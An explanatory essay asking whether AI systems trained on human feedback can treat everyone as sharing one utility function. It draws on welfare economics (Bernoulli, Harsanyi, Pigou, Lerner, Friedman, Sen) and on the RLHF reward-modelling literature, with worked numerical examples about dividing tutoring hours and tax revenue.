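# Can AI systems that aggregate human preferences assume that everyone shares a utility function?

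## Utility, marginal utility and turning many people's feedback into one objective

Aggregating preferences means combining what many people want into one ranking or score that somebody can act on. Committees and governments have always had to do this. AI developers now do it too, because they train a single system on some people's judgements and then provide it to many others.

Suppose a school lets an AI system divide ten hours of tutoring a week between two pupils, Ada and Ben, based only on which timetable each pupil prefers in a series of pairs. Both pick whichever timetable gives them more hours. The system can infer what each pupil wants, but however many picks it sees, it can't tell whether moving an hour from Ada to Ben would help Ben more than it would hurt Ada. The same problem arises if both pupils ask the same question and the system can give only one answer, but Ada likes short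 answers and Ben likes long ones. One of them has to lose out, and the system can't tell from their picks which of them it should be.

The problem of comparing people's utilities arises even without AI. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) describes having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend should get it. One natural test is which friend would enjoy the concert most. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility. Such comparisons, Harsanyi writes, "would pose no problem if all individuals had the same utility function". Anyone could then work out how much a friend would get from the ticket by asking how much they themselves would get from it in the friend's position. But Harsanyi adds that people's utility functions differ because their tastes do. Whether an AI system may treat everyone's utility function as the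 same, and what it would be assuming if it did, depends on what a utility function is.

### Utility functions

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. "Better" can mean either that an option makes a person better off or that the person prefers it. ‘Utility’ (Broome, 1999) traces the word back to Jeremy Bentham, who used it for a thing's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s, and later economists used the word for the benefit itself, so a person's utility came to mean how well off that person is. In the definition that is now official in economic theory, a utility function only represents preferences, so one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it.

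In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists slide between using "utility" to represent preferences and using it to mean wellbeing. He would rather nobody used it for wellbeing. Preferences and wellbeing diverge whenever somebody prefers what is worse for them. The distinction matters for AI because feedback expresses preferences, while the reasons for caring how an hour of tutoring is divided mostly concern wellbeing.

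Some utility functions are ordinal, meaning they represent only a ranking, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. This makes arithmetic on them unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two even gambles. The first is between options with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and the second is between options with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the ranking of the four options but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

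A cardinal utility function also makes the sizes of one person's gains comparable with each other. A bare ranking cannot supply that information. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to extract it from choices between gambles. In the encyclopedia's illustration, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer the traveller a lottery whose only prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveller would as soon have the lottery ticket as a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok must have

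¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person can rank every pair of gambles, never ranks them in a circle, and meets a few further conditions, then there is a function, called a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their chances.

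The utility function is unique only up to the choice of zero and unit. We could just as correctly give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, but we would then have to give Bangkok 4. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in where zero is and how big a degree is. On both holiday scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, and the meaningful quantities are ratios of this kind.

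The theorem does not show that the numbers measure wellbeing, or that two people with the same numbers are equally well off, though people often assume both. Broome argues that the numbers need not measure wellbeing, since they are constructed to describe choices under risk, and a person might reasonably avoid risks to their own wellbeing. As for comparing people, a second traveller could have the same ranking and the same 3/4 point, and so the same 0, 0.75 and 1, even if one traveller would be thrilled to visit Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad of three dull trips.

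### Marginal utility

Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of a good. It diminishes when each further unit adds less than the last. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used this idea in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* to explain why rich and poor people should value the same gamble differently. In his example, a lottery ticket pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability, so it pays 10,000 on average. Bernoulli thought that a very poor man who owned the ticket would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He explained this by proposing that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth.

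Ten years earlier, Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had suggested a simpler curve in a letter. He treated utility as the square root of the amount, so forty million ducats give twice the satisfaction of ten million. Cramer's function looks like this when applied to hours of tutoring.

| Hours | Utility (square root of hours) | Marginal utility of the last hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | – |
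| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The right-hand column makes sense only if utility is cardinal. Squaring the numbers in the middle column gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which keeps the ranking the same but makes every hour add exactly 1. Someone who knows only how Ada ranks timetables therefore can't conclude that Ada's marginal utility falls.

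Bernoulli's curve described a single person at different levels of wealth. He acknowledged that some people care more about one ducat than poorer people care about several, but set them aside because his argument didn't compare different people. He also described a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats, needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and values that gain more than a poorer man who is already free would. Bernoulli called such cases exceedingly rare, but they show that "a tenth hour adds less for Ada than Ada's first" is a different claim from "a tenth hour adds less for Ada than a first hour would for Ben". The table supports the second claim only if Ada and Ben share the function in it, measured on the same scale.

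### Two rules for weighing people

Suppose for the moment that the AI system somehow has numbers for both pupils' wellbeing. It still needs a rule for combining them. Write uᵢ(x) for the utility of person i under option x, with n people in all. The utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest sum:

choose x to maximise u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x).

The maximin rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, picks the option in which the worst-off person is as well off as possible:

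choose x to maximise the smallest of u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x).

The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose one timetable gives Ada a utility of 9 and Ben 2, and another gives Ada 5 and Ben 4. The sums are 11 and 9, so the utilitarian rule picks the first timetable. The lowest utilities are 2 and 4, so the maximin rule picks the second.

The utilitarian and maximin rules also require different facts about people, as Harsanyi explains. Adding utilities requires knowing who gains more from a change (a unit comparison), while finding the worst-off person requires knowing who is better off (a level comparison). The timetables show how each rule's pick can change when nobody has made the comparison it requires. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by three doesn't change what Ben would choose, but the sums become 15 and 17, so the utilitarian rule changes its pick. Adding ten to each of Ben's original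 numbers also leaves Ben's choices unchanged. The utilitarian rule then keeps its original pick, but the smallest numbers become 9 and 5, so the maximin rule changes its pick.

Assuming a shared utility function would be convenient because it seems to provide the missing scale for comparing people's utilities, without anyone having to look for it. But it would also hide any real differences in what people get from the same resources. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a disabled person and others with the same income.

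### From comparisons to a trained system

Most developers of language models start from people's choices between outputs rather than from utilities. The standard way to use those choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. People watched two clips, each a second or two long, and said which showed the better behaviour. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

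Researchers then applied RLHF to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors supplied the judgements. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate answers that people have written. It then follows four steps.

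In the first, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the best or ranks them all. Choosing is far easier than writing an ideal answer. But a pairwise choice may hide how intense the preference was, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because the record is the same whether the annotator barely favours one answer or detests the other.

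In the second step, the developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They usually build it, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, by taking a language model, removing its last layer and putting in its place one that outputs a single number. Scores have to be connected with choices somehow, and the usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

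probability that an annotator prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that an annotator chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until its probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, so if annotators choose A over B in 73 cases out of 100, A should end up scoring about one point higher than B.

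The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same 0.73, so a reward model, like a von Neumann–Morgenstern function, has no natural zero. Its unit comes from something different, though. The gambles in the holiday example measured one traveller's gains against each other, whereas a one-point gap in reward means that about 73 in 100 choices favour the higher-scoring option. The formula does not distinguish between 100 choices made by one hesitant person and 100 made by a divided crowd.

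The third step trains the AI system using the reward model. The system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, the system could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well, so developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the system moves away from the model it started as. Developers repeat these steps, collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF as a continuing process.

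Finally, the system is released to users, who are a far larger and more varied group than the people whose preferences it was fitted to. The same scores have shaped the answers all of them receive. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that such fitting assumes there is one true reward function, which people's choices reflect apart from noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that under this assumption, annotators are interchangeable.

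For Ada and Ben, this means the short answer gets one score and the long answer another, and both of them read whichever answer scores higher. What must be true of people for one score to represent all of them?

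## Four meanings of a shared utility function

"A shared utility function" can mean four things. It can mean that everybody ranks the answers in the same way, which must be true for one score to represent everybody. It can mean that an hour of tutoring does as much for Ada as it would for Ben. It can mean that one formula covers both pupils once it takes account of how they differ. Or it can mean only that we can measure their gains in the same units. The table names each claim. The symbol x stands for a whole allocation, xᵢ for what person i gets from it, and Rᵢ for a list of that person's characteristics.

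| Claim | What it says | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | Everyone ranks the AI's outputs alike, and disagreement is noise | One function r for all: each person is likelier to choose A than B exactly when r(A) > r(B) |
| Same function | Everyone gets the same utility from the same personal holdings | uᵢ(x) = u(xᵢ) |
| Same extended function | Everyone's utility follows one function once personal characteristics are inputs to it | uᵢ(x) = V(xᵢ, Rᵢ) |
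| Same scale | People's functions may differ, but their units mean the same | A gain of 1 in uᵢ is as large as a gain of 1 in uⱼ |

### Same ranking

A single reward model's scores can represent everyone only if the same-ranking claim is true. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call this claim the "preference homogeneity assumption" in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Annotators can still disagree about some pairs under this assumption, because the usual model of choice treats people as noisily rational. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, people tend to pick the option with the higher utility, and a "rationality parameter" β sets how reliably they do so. For two answers, this model is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores multiplied by β.

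An annotator with β = 0 picks at random. If A scores one point more than B, an annotator with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. These two annotators will often disagree even though they share the same ranking. Some of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey let β vary between annotators, which allows for different error rates but not for different preferences.

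For Ada and Ben, the same-ranking claim implies that one length of answer is better for both pupils and that whoever picks the other has made a mistake. That would be hard to believe if Ben picked the long answer nineteen times out of twenty. But training data often come from anonymous annotators, so nobody can check whether the same person keeps dissenting. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per annotator, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences. The same-ranking claim is true of the first population but badly wrong about the second.

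Some disagreement between annotators is probably noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded choices have no preference behind them. But annotators also interpret requests differently and hold different values, according to the research that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews. One study it cites, PRISM, found that preferences about AI behaviour among 1,500 participants from 75 countries were subjective and depended on context. It is very unlikely that all of this variation is error.

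### Same function

When Harsanyi wrote that a common utility function would make comparisons easy, he was referring to what people have, not how they rank an AI's answers. Under this assumption, if Ben had the same resources as Ada, he would be as well off as she is. This could help a planner that divides money or tutoring, because it could use a single curve to work out how much any share would benefit anyone.

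However, people with the same utility function can still disagree about everything the planner might do. Suppose the planner divides 100 units of a good between Ada and Ben, who each get utility √x from their own share x and don't care about the other's.

| Split (Ada, Ben) | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (64, 36) | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| (50, 50) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
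| (36, 64) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| (0, 100) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ada ranks the outcomes from the top of the table to the bottom, with (100, 0) first and (0, 100) last, and Ben ranks them in the opposite order. The same-function claim is still exactly true of them, so it doesn't imply the same-ranking claim.

This affects what a system can learn. Suppose a developer shows Ada and Ben every pair of splits, and both always choose the one they prefer. Every pair then gets one vote each way, and a reward model fitted to the votes will give all five splits the same score. The even split will score no higher than the extremes, although the sum of utilities is about 14.1 for the even split and only 10 for either extreme.

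The last column of the table depends on reading utility as wellbeing. If √x only represented each pupil's preferences, Ada and Ben could have identical curves and still get very different benefits from an hour, like the two travellers who gave Bangkok the same 0.75. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) remark that classical welfare economics often avoided comparisons between people by assuming that all consumers had the same underlying preference. They cite landmark work on taxation theory by William Vickrey (1945) and James Mirrlees (1971).

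### Same extended function

People get different utility from the same resources. To account for this, Harsanyi proposes an extended utility function V, which takes as inputs both a person's resources and a list of the psychological characteristics that their genes, education and experience have produced. He assumes that this list explains every difference between people's utility functions, so V is the same for everyone.

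As a simple example, let a pupil's utility be V(x, k) = k√x, where x is hours of tutoring and k is how readily the pupil learns. If k is 2 for Ada and 1 for Ben, four hours give Ada a utility of 4 and Ben a utility of 2. The same-function claim is false for them because equal hours give them unequal utility, but the same-extended-function claim is true because Ben would also get 4 if he learned as readily as Ada. A planner that relied on V would therefore have to find out both each pupil's k and V's shape. Harsanyi admits we know very little about V's shape.

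### Same scale

Any scheme that adds people's utilities together needs their units to match, whatever else it assumes about them. Caradonna and Raines turn this into an exact condition. They call people's utilities comparable when there is some kind of change to the world that adds the same amount to everyone's utility, wherever they start from. In their simplest example there are two goods, and person s has the utility function

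uₛ = vₛ(amount of good 2) + amount of good 1.

People can value good 2 in any way they like, but one more unit of good 1 always adds exactly 1 to a person's utility. Suppose good 1 is money, and Ada would pay £2 to get short answers instead of long ones, while Ben would pay £5 to get long answers instead of short ones. Ada and Ben rank the answers differently and have different utility functions, but we can still compare 2 with 5 and conclude that long answers give the larger total utility.

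An obvious worry about this example is that it makes a pound add the same amount to a rich person's utility as to a poor person's, which people who believe in the diminishing marginal utility of money deny. Caradonna and Raines say that they are not measuring what people feel. Their condition specifies when a planner can consistently treat several people's utility numbers as having the same unit. Often more than one unit would qualify, so the planner needs some further reason to choose between them.

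Identical rankings don't supply a common scale either. Caradonna and Raines prove that if two utility functions represent the same preference but one is a nonlinear transformation of the other, they have no common unit. Suppose Ada's utility from x hours is √x and Ben's is x. Both prefer more hours to fewer. The first hour adds 1 for each of them, but the fourth adds 1 for Ben and only 0.27 for Ada. They have no common unit because the only change that always adds 1 to Ben's utility is an extra hour, which doesn't always add 1 to Ada's.

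The same-scale claim can be hard to spot inside a training method. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning the average utility of annotators with different preferences, using response times to judge how strong each preference is. In the model, an annotator comparing two answers gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, then chooses. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so a quick choice suggests a large difference in utility. The annotators' utilities can differ, but the main version of the method makes the substantial assumption that they all have the same threshold. A cautious annotator, who waits for more evidence before choosing, could look like one who cares less. Echenique and colleagues recognise the problem and discuss possible adjustments.

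### Dividing a good and showing everyone the same answer

Diminishing marginal utility matters when an AI system decides how much of something each person gets. In 2020, for example, the government of Togo used machine learning on mobile phone records to identify the poorest people in its 100 poorest districts for emergency cash payments. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, compared this method with other ways of choosing recipients. One of their measures was total welfare, which they calculated by applying the same utility curve, with diminishing marginal utility, to everyone's consumption.

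Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, used a curve of the same family in a simulated programme based on a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. With their settings, a transfer of $100 to a household that consumes w dollars a year raises its utility by

1 / (2w²) − 1 / (2(w + 100)²).

This comes to about seven and a half times as much for a household living on $1,000 as for one living on $2,000. When the aim was only to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, the best plan was to expand, at the same time, the payments and the surveys used to find poor households. With the curve, it was better to spend much of the initial budget on surveys, because distinguishing very poor households from less poor ones mattered more.

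Both calculations use the same-function claim, so they assign the same gain from $100 to any two households with the same measured consumption, even if one spends half its money on medicine. Aiken and colleagues do adjust consumption for local prices and household make-up, which is a small step towards an extended function.

Things are different when everyone gets the same answer. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, an AI system must write one summary for three equally common types of reader.

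| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 4 |

One reader's summary does not shrink when another reader gets one, so the developer has no good to move from people with plenty of it to people with little. Learning that all three types of reader have diminishing marginal utility of money would not help the developer choose a length. The choice does depend on the scale of the utilities. Tripling the numbers in the third row would not change that reader's ranking, but it would give the medium summary the highest sum, 5.

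Diminishing marginal utility might still apply indirectly. A long summary takes a few minutes to read, and losing those minutes may be worse for a reader with little spare time. But to use that argument, the developer would need to know how much spare time the readers have, which the developer can't infer from their choices between summaries.

Taxation mixes the two kinds of case, since everybody faces one tax schedule but each person lives on their own after-tax income. In Zheng, Trott and colleagues' *The AI Economist* (2021), an AI planner learns to set tax rates for simulated workers, who learn how to respond. The workers all have the same utility function, in which money has diminishing marginal utility and labour lowers utility, but they differ in skill. A skilled worker and an unskilled one can therefore want opposite tax rates, much as Ada and Ben want opposite splits. Diminishing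 marginal utility matters because the planner shares the tax revenue equally, which moves money from high earners to low earners.

Zheng and colleagues also weight each worker's utility by the inverse of the worker's pre-tax income in their utilitarian objective. The utility of a worker who earns a tenth as much therefore gets ten times the weight, in addition to any advantage the utility curve already gives the poor. The planner's preference for redistribution thus comes partly from the shared function and partly from a separate decision about whose gains matter more. The workers share a utility function only because the economy's designers gave them all the same one.

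*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to play up to 100 workers with different backgrounds, such as an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. In one version, all the workers have the same utility function of income and labour. In another, workers lose a fixed amount of utility if they are dissatisfied with the taxes, which depends on their persona. This is close to an extended function, with the persona as one of the inputs. But somebody has to decide how much an entrepreneur's dissatisfaction counts relative to a teacher's income. Karten and colleagues had language models choose the size of the penalty, so that a tax schedule one bracket away from what a worker wanted would halve that worker's utility.

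## Why identical functions and diminishing marginal utility lead to equal shares

When an AI system does have something to divide, the assumption of a shared utility function can give it a definite answer. In the earlier example, in which Ada and Ben share 100 units and both have the function √x, the even split has the largest sum. The same holds for any shared function with diminishing marginal utility. The argument has five premises:

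1. The total is fixed, so dividing it differently doesn't make it larger or smaller.
2. Each person gets utility only from their own share.
3. Everyone has the same utility function, on the same scale.
4. Marginal utility diminishes.
5. The best division is the one with the largest sum of utilities.

Premises 1 and 2 describe what economists call a pure distribution problem, which is how to divide a fixed amount of one good among people who each care only about their own share.

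If Ada has 80 units and Ben has 20, and each gets utility √x from x units, moving one unit from Ada to Ben lowers her utility by 0.056 and raises his by 0.110, so the sum rises. A small enough transfer to the person with less raises the sum from any uneven split, because that person is on a steeper part of the same curve. The sum is therefore highest when each has 50 units.

Calculus gives the same answer. Write u′(x) for the marginal utility of someone who has x units. If Ada gets a and Ben gets 100 − a, the sum is u(a) + u(100 − a), and its slope as Ada's share grows is

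u′(a) − u′(100 − a).

The sum of the two people's utilities is highest where its slope is zero, which is where their marginal utilities are equal. Both people have the same utility function, and marginal utility always falls as a share grows, so their marginal utilities are equal only when their shares are equal, at 50 each. If each person's utility is √x, the sum is 14.14 at 50/50 and 13.42 at 80/20. With more than two people, the same reasoning applies to every pair, so all the shares must be equal.

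The utilitarian rule requires only equal marginal utilities. Ada and Ben also end up equally well off, but only because they have the same utility function, so Sen regards this equality as an accident.

### Dropping the premises

If marginal utility is constant, so that u(x) = x, every split gives a total utility of 100 and the utilitarian rule ranks them all equally. If marginal utility increases, as with u(x) = x², the even split gives a total of 5,000, while giving everything to one pupil gives 10,000. Marginal utilities are still equal at 50/50, but that is now the worst split. Bernoulli's example of a rich prisoner shows how this could happen. If two prisoners each needed 2,000 ducats to buy their freedom and there were only 2,000 to share, an even split would free neither.

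If everybody has the same utility function and always prefers more, whoever has fewer units is worse off. The maximin rule therefore gives equal shares whether marginal utility falls, rises or stays constant.

The economist James Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, objected to treating each consumer as "a separate island of satisfaction". A man who improves the look of his house may please his neighbours, and one who shows off a diamond ring may make them envious. Equal shares can still maximise total utility when people are envious. If each pupil's utility is √(own share) − ½√(other's share), the sum is ½(√a + √b), where a and b are Ada's and Ben's shares, which is still highest at 50/50. But if only Ben is envious, the sum is ½√a + √b, which is highest when Ada gets 20 units and Ben gets 80, so his envy gains him 30 units.

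The total may also depend on how people expect it to be divided. Suppose an even split discourages work, so that there are only 90 units to share. Giving each pupil 45 produces utilities that sum to 13.42, the same as dividing 100 units 80/20. If the total fell below 90, the uneven split would be better. Arthur Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, warned that badly designed transfers could shrink a country's income so much that even the poor ended up with less. He added that transfers could also raise income, since people who are less poor are better able to acquire skills and work hard.

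### Equal capacity for satisfaction

People have argued longest over the premise that everyone has the same utility function. Marco Guidi explains in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* that Bentham adopted a version of it in a manuscript from the start of the French Revolution. Bentham knew that people enjoy different things, but since nobody could determine how much happiness each person was capable of, he proposed assuming that the amount was the same for all. He thought this assumption was at least as close to the truth as any other general one.

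In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth showed what follows if people do not share a utility function. He defined a person with a greater capacity for happiness as one who gets more pleasure from any given amount of means, and from any given increase. He then imagined giving everyone just enough means to reach zero happiness and handing out the rest in small portions, each to whoever would gain the most pleasure from it. The first portion goes to a person with the highest capacity. That person's marginal pleasure then falls, so the next portion goes to someone else with the same capacity. People with less capacity receive nothing more until those with the most have so much that another portion would add more pleasure elsewhere. Edgeworth concluded that people with equal capacity should have equal means, and that people with more capacity should have more.

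He had already put capacity into a formula in a book of 1877. As Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reports it, a being's pleasure is

k × (f(y) − f(β)),

where y is the amount of stimulus, β is the least amount that gives any pleasure, f is a curve that flattens as y grows, and k is the capacity for pleasure. To see how much k matters, take f to be the square root and β to be zero. Pleasure is then k√y, the same form as the extended function for pupils who learn at different speeds. Marginal pleasure is k / (2√y), and making it equal for two people means giving them shares in proportion to the squares of their capacities. Somebody with twice the capacity gets four times as much.

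Edgeworth had no measurements of k. He assumed that it rose with evolution, and he used supposed differences in capacity to explain the privileges of men, the talented and "civilised" people. Baccini argues that this made existing hierarchies look like facts of nature. Edgeworth admitted that some of his applications relied on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences. His derivation is correct for any values of k, but it does not support the values he chose.

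Pigou used the same reasoning to argue for redistribution in *The Economics of Welfare* (last revised in 1932). He argued that moving income from a rich man to a poor man "of similar temperament" must increase total satisfaction, because it satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. He conceded that this would be seriously doubtful if the rich were inherently better at turning income into satisfaction. He also considered the objection that their upbringing had made them better at it, and replied that poor people who kept a higher income would develop the ability to enjoy it, especially over a generation. On this view, differences in capacity that result from unequal incomes can't justify keeping incomes unequal.

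In 1920, Hugh Dalton proposed measuring inequality by the welfare lost to it. He explicitly assumed that income produces welfare in the same way for everyone, and compared the total welfare that equal incomes would give with actual total welfare. With square-root utilities, an even split between two people gives about 5% more total welfare than an 80/20 split.

Even with identical functions, making a distribution less unequal does not always raise total utility. Pigou argued that reducing the spread of incomes, measured by their squared distances from the average, would probably raise total satisfaction, but he noted Dalton's finding that this probability is low when many incomes are far from the average. Suppose three people share 30 units. The squared distances add up to 150 if they have 0, 15 and 15, and to 216 if they have 4, 4 and 22. But with square-root utilities, total utility is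 7.75 in the first distribution and 8.69 in the second, because everyone has something in the second.

Lionel Robbins objected that equal capacity for satisfaction is an assumption rather than a finding. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted in a 1997 collection, he recalled the story of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's system because he thought himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but he did not think science could settle the disagreement. If the Brahmin were right, and utility rose with the square root of each person's share, maximising total utility would give him a hundred times the untouchable's share. Robbins was content for economists to assume equal capacity, as long as they recognised that the justification was ethical. He described the practical implications of his dispute with other economists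 as "very slender".

In 1951 Pigou defended the assumption while accepting that nobody could prove it. He argued that random groups of people from the same country are much alike, on average, in the features we can test, so they are probably much alike in other ways too. He noted that everyone relies on this inference in practical life, just as everyone believes that other people exist without being able to prove it. He therefore put the burden of proof on those who deny that capacities are similar.

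He claimed that representative members of groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and the citizens of Leeds, get similar satisfaction from the same amount unless there is "a special reason to believe the contrary". He did not claim this of any two individuals. His claim is a reasonable basis for taxing a large group of rich people to help a large group of poor people, since individual differences tend to average out. It is much weaker support for giving Ada and Ben equal shares, because two pupils may differ a great deal and their school may know it.

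### Lerner's argument from ignorance

In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner argued for equal shares without assuming that everyone has the same utility function. He supposed instead that whoever divides the income doesn't know which function belongs to whom.

Suppose one pupil has the utility function √x and the other has ½√x, and the planner thinks each pupil is equally likely to have √x. The table shows the sum of utilities in each case.

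| Split (Ada, Ben) | Sum if Ada has √x | Sum if Ben has √x | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 10.00 | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| (80, 20) | 11.18 | 8.94 | 10.06 |
| (50, 50) | 10.61 | 10.61 | 10.61 |
| (20, 80) | 8.94 | 11.18 | 10.06 |
| (0, 100) | 5.00 | 10.00 | 7.50 |

Moving from 50/50 to 80/20 raises the sum by 0.57 if Ada has √x but lowers it by 1.66 if Ben does. Since the two cases are equally likely, the planner should expect the move to lower the sum. Lerner argued more generally that a move away from equality, made without knowing who has which utility function, is as likely to help as to hurt, but the probable loss is larger than the probable gain.

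The algebra shows how this is related to the original argument. Ada's expected utility from a units is ½ × √a + ½ × ½√a, which is ¾√a. Ben's expected utility from b units is ¾√b for the same reason. The expected sum is therefore

¾(√a + √b),

which is highest at 50/50, where it is 10.61. The pupils' actual functions differ, but their expected functions are identical, so the equal-shares proof applies to those instead. The planner doesn't even need to know that one function is half the other. Any two multiples of √x would lead to equal shares, as long as the planner had no idea who had which.

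Lerner's argument still requires that comparing people's satisfactions makes sense. Milton Friedman's *Lerner on the Economics of Control* (1947) lists this first among five assumptions it needs. Another is that total income doesn't depend on how it is divided. Lerner knew this was false and accepted that equality would have to be balanced against incentives.

Friedman also objected to Lerner's appeal to "equal ignorance", because not knowing which pupil has √x is different from knowing that each has a 50% chance of having it. Other economists made the same complaint, including Ian Little, who wrote that "From complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow".

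Friedman thought he could repair the proof by replacing ignorance with the assumption that people's incomes are statistically independent of their capacity to enjoy them. If we grouped people by utility function, every group would then have the same average income. Because people within a group have the same function, equal incomes there would give the highest total utility. Since the groups have the same average, everyone would get the same income.

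This version needs no probabilities about individuals, but it can be false. If growing up rich makes people better at enjoying money, capacity and income are correlated, and equalising incomes might lower total utility. Friedman's repair also barely applies to two particular pupils, since capacity and income can be independent only across a population.

Friedman's more serious objection was that Lerner's case for equality depends on not knowing people's capacities for satisfaction. He argued that talk of these capacities is meaningless unless it is at least conceivable to determine them. He imagined a technique that did so and identified a hundred Americans as such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising total utility would mean giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. If utility is proportional to the square root of income, this would require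 a capacity only a hundred times that person's. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept the result, and concluded that equality was a more fundamental aim than maximising total satisfaction.

### Weaker assumptions about ignorance

In *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (2021), Rush Stewart sets out a more general version of Lerner's theorem, which he credits to Sen's *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution* (1973). The planner can replace the sum of utilities with any measure of social welfare that rises with each person's utility, treats people symmetrically and is concave, which means roughly that it never favours inequality in utilities for its own sake. If every assignment of utility functions to people is equally likely, equal incomes still give the highest expected welfare.

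Sen also proved a version without probabilities. If each person might have any of the functions, and no function allows utility to fall without limit, then equal incomes give the highest worst-case sum of utilities. In the table, the lower of the two sums at 50/50 is 10.61, and every other split has a lower worst case. This use of maximin guards against the worst assignment of functions to people, so it differs from the rule that favours the worst-off person.

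But preparing for the worst can be too cautious. Stewart gives an example with a hundred possible cases. One option yields a millionth of a unit in every case. The other yields a ten-millionth in one case and an astronomically large amount in the other ninety-nine. A planner who looks only at the worst case will choose the first option.

Stewart's own approach represents complete ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities, instead of picking one. Different probabilities can lead to different best divisions, so the planner needs a rule for choosing a division. One permissive rule accepts any division that gives the highest expected welfare for at least one probability in the set. Equal shares always pass, because the set includes the probability that makes every assignment equally likely. But in the example with √x and ½√x, every split between 20/80 and 80/20 also passes, so under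 this rule complete ignorance allows equal shares without requiring them.

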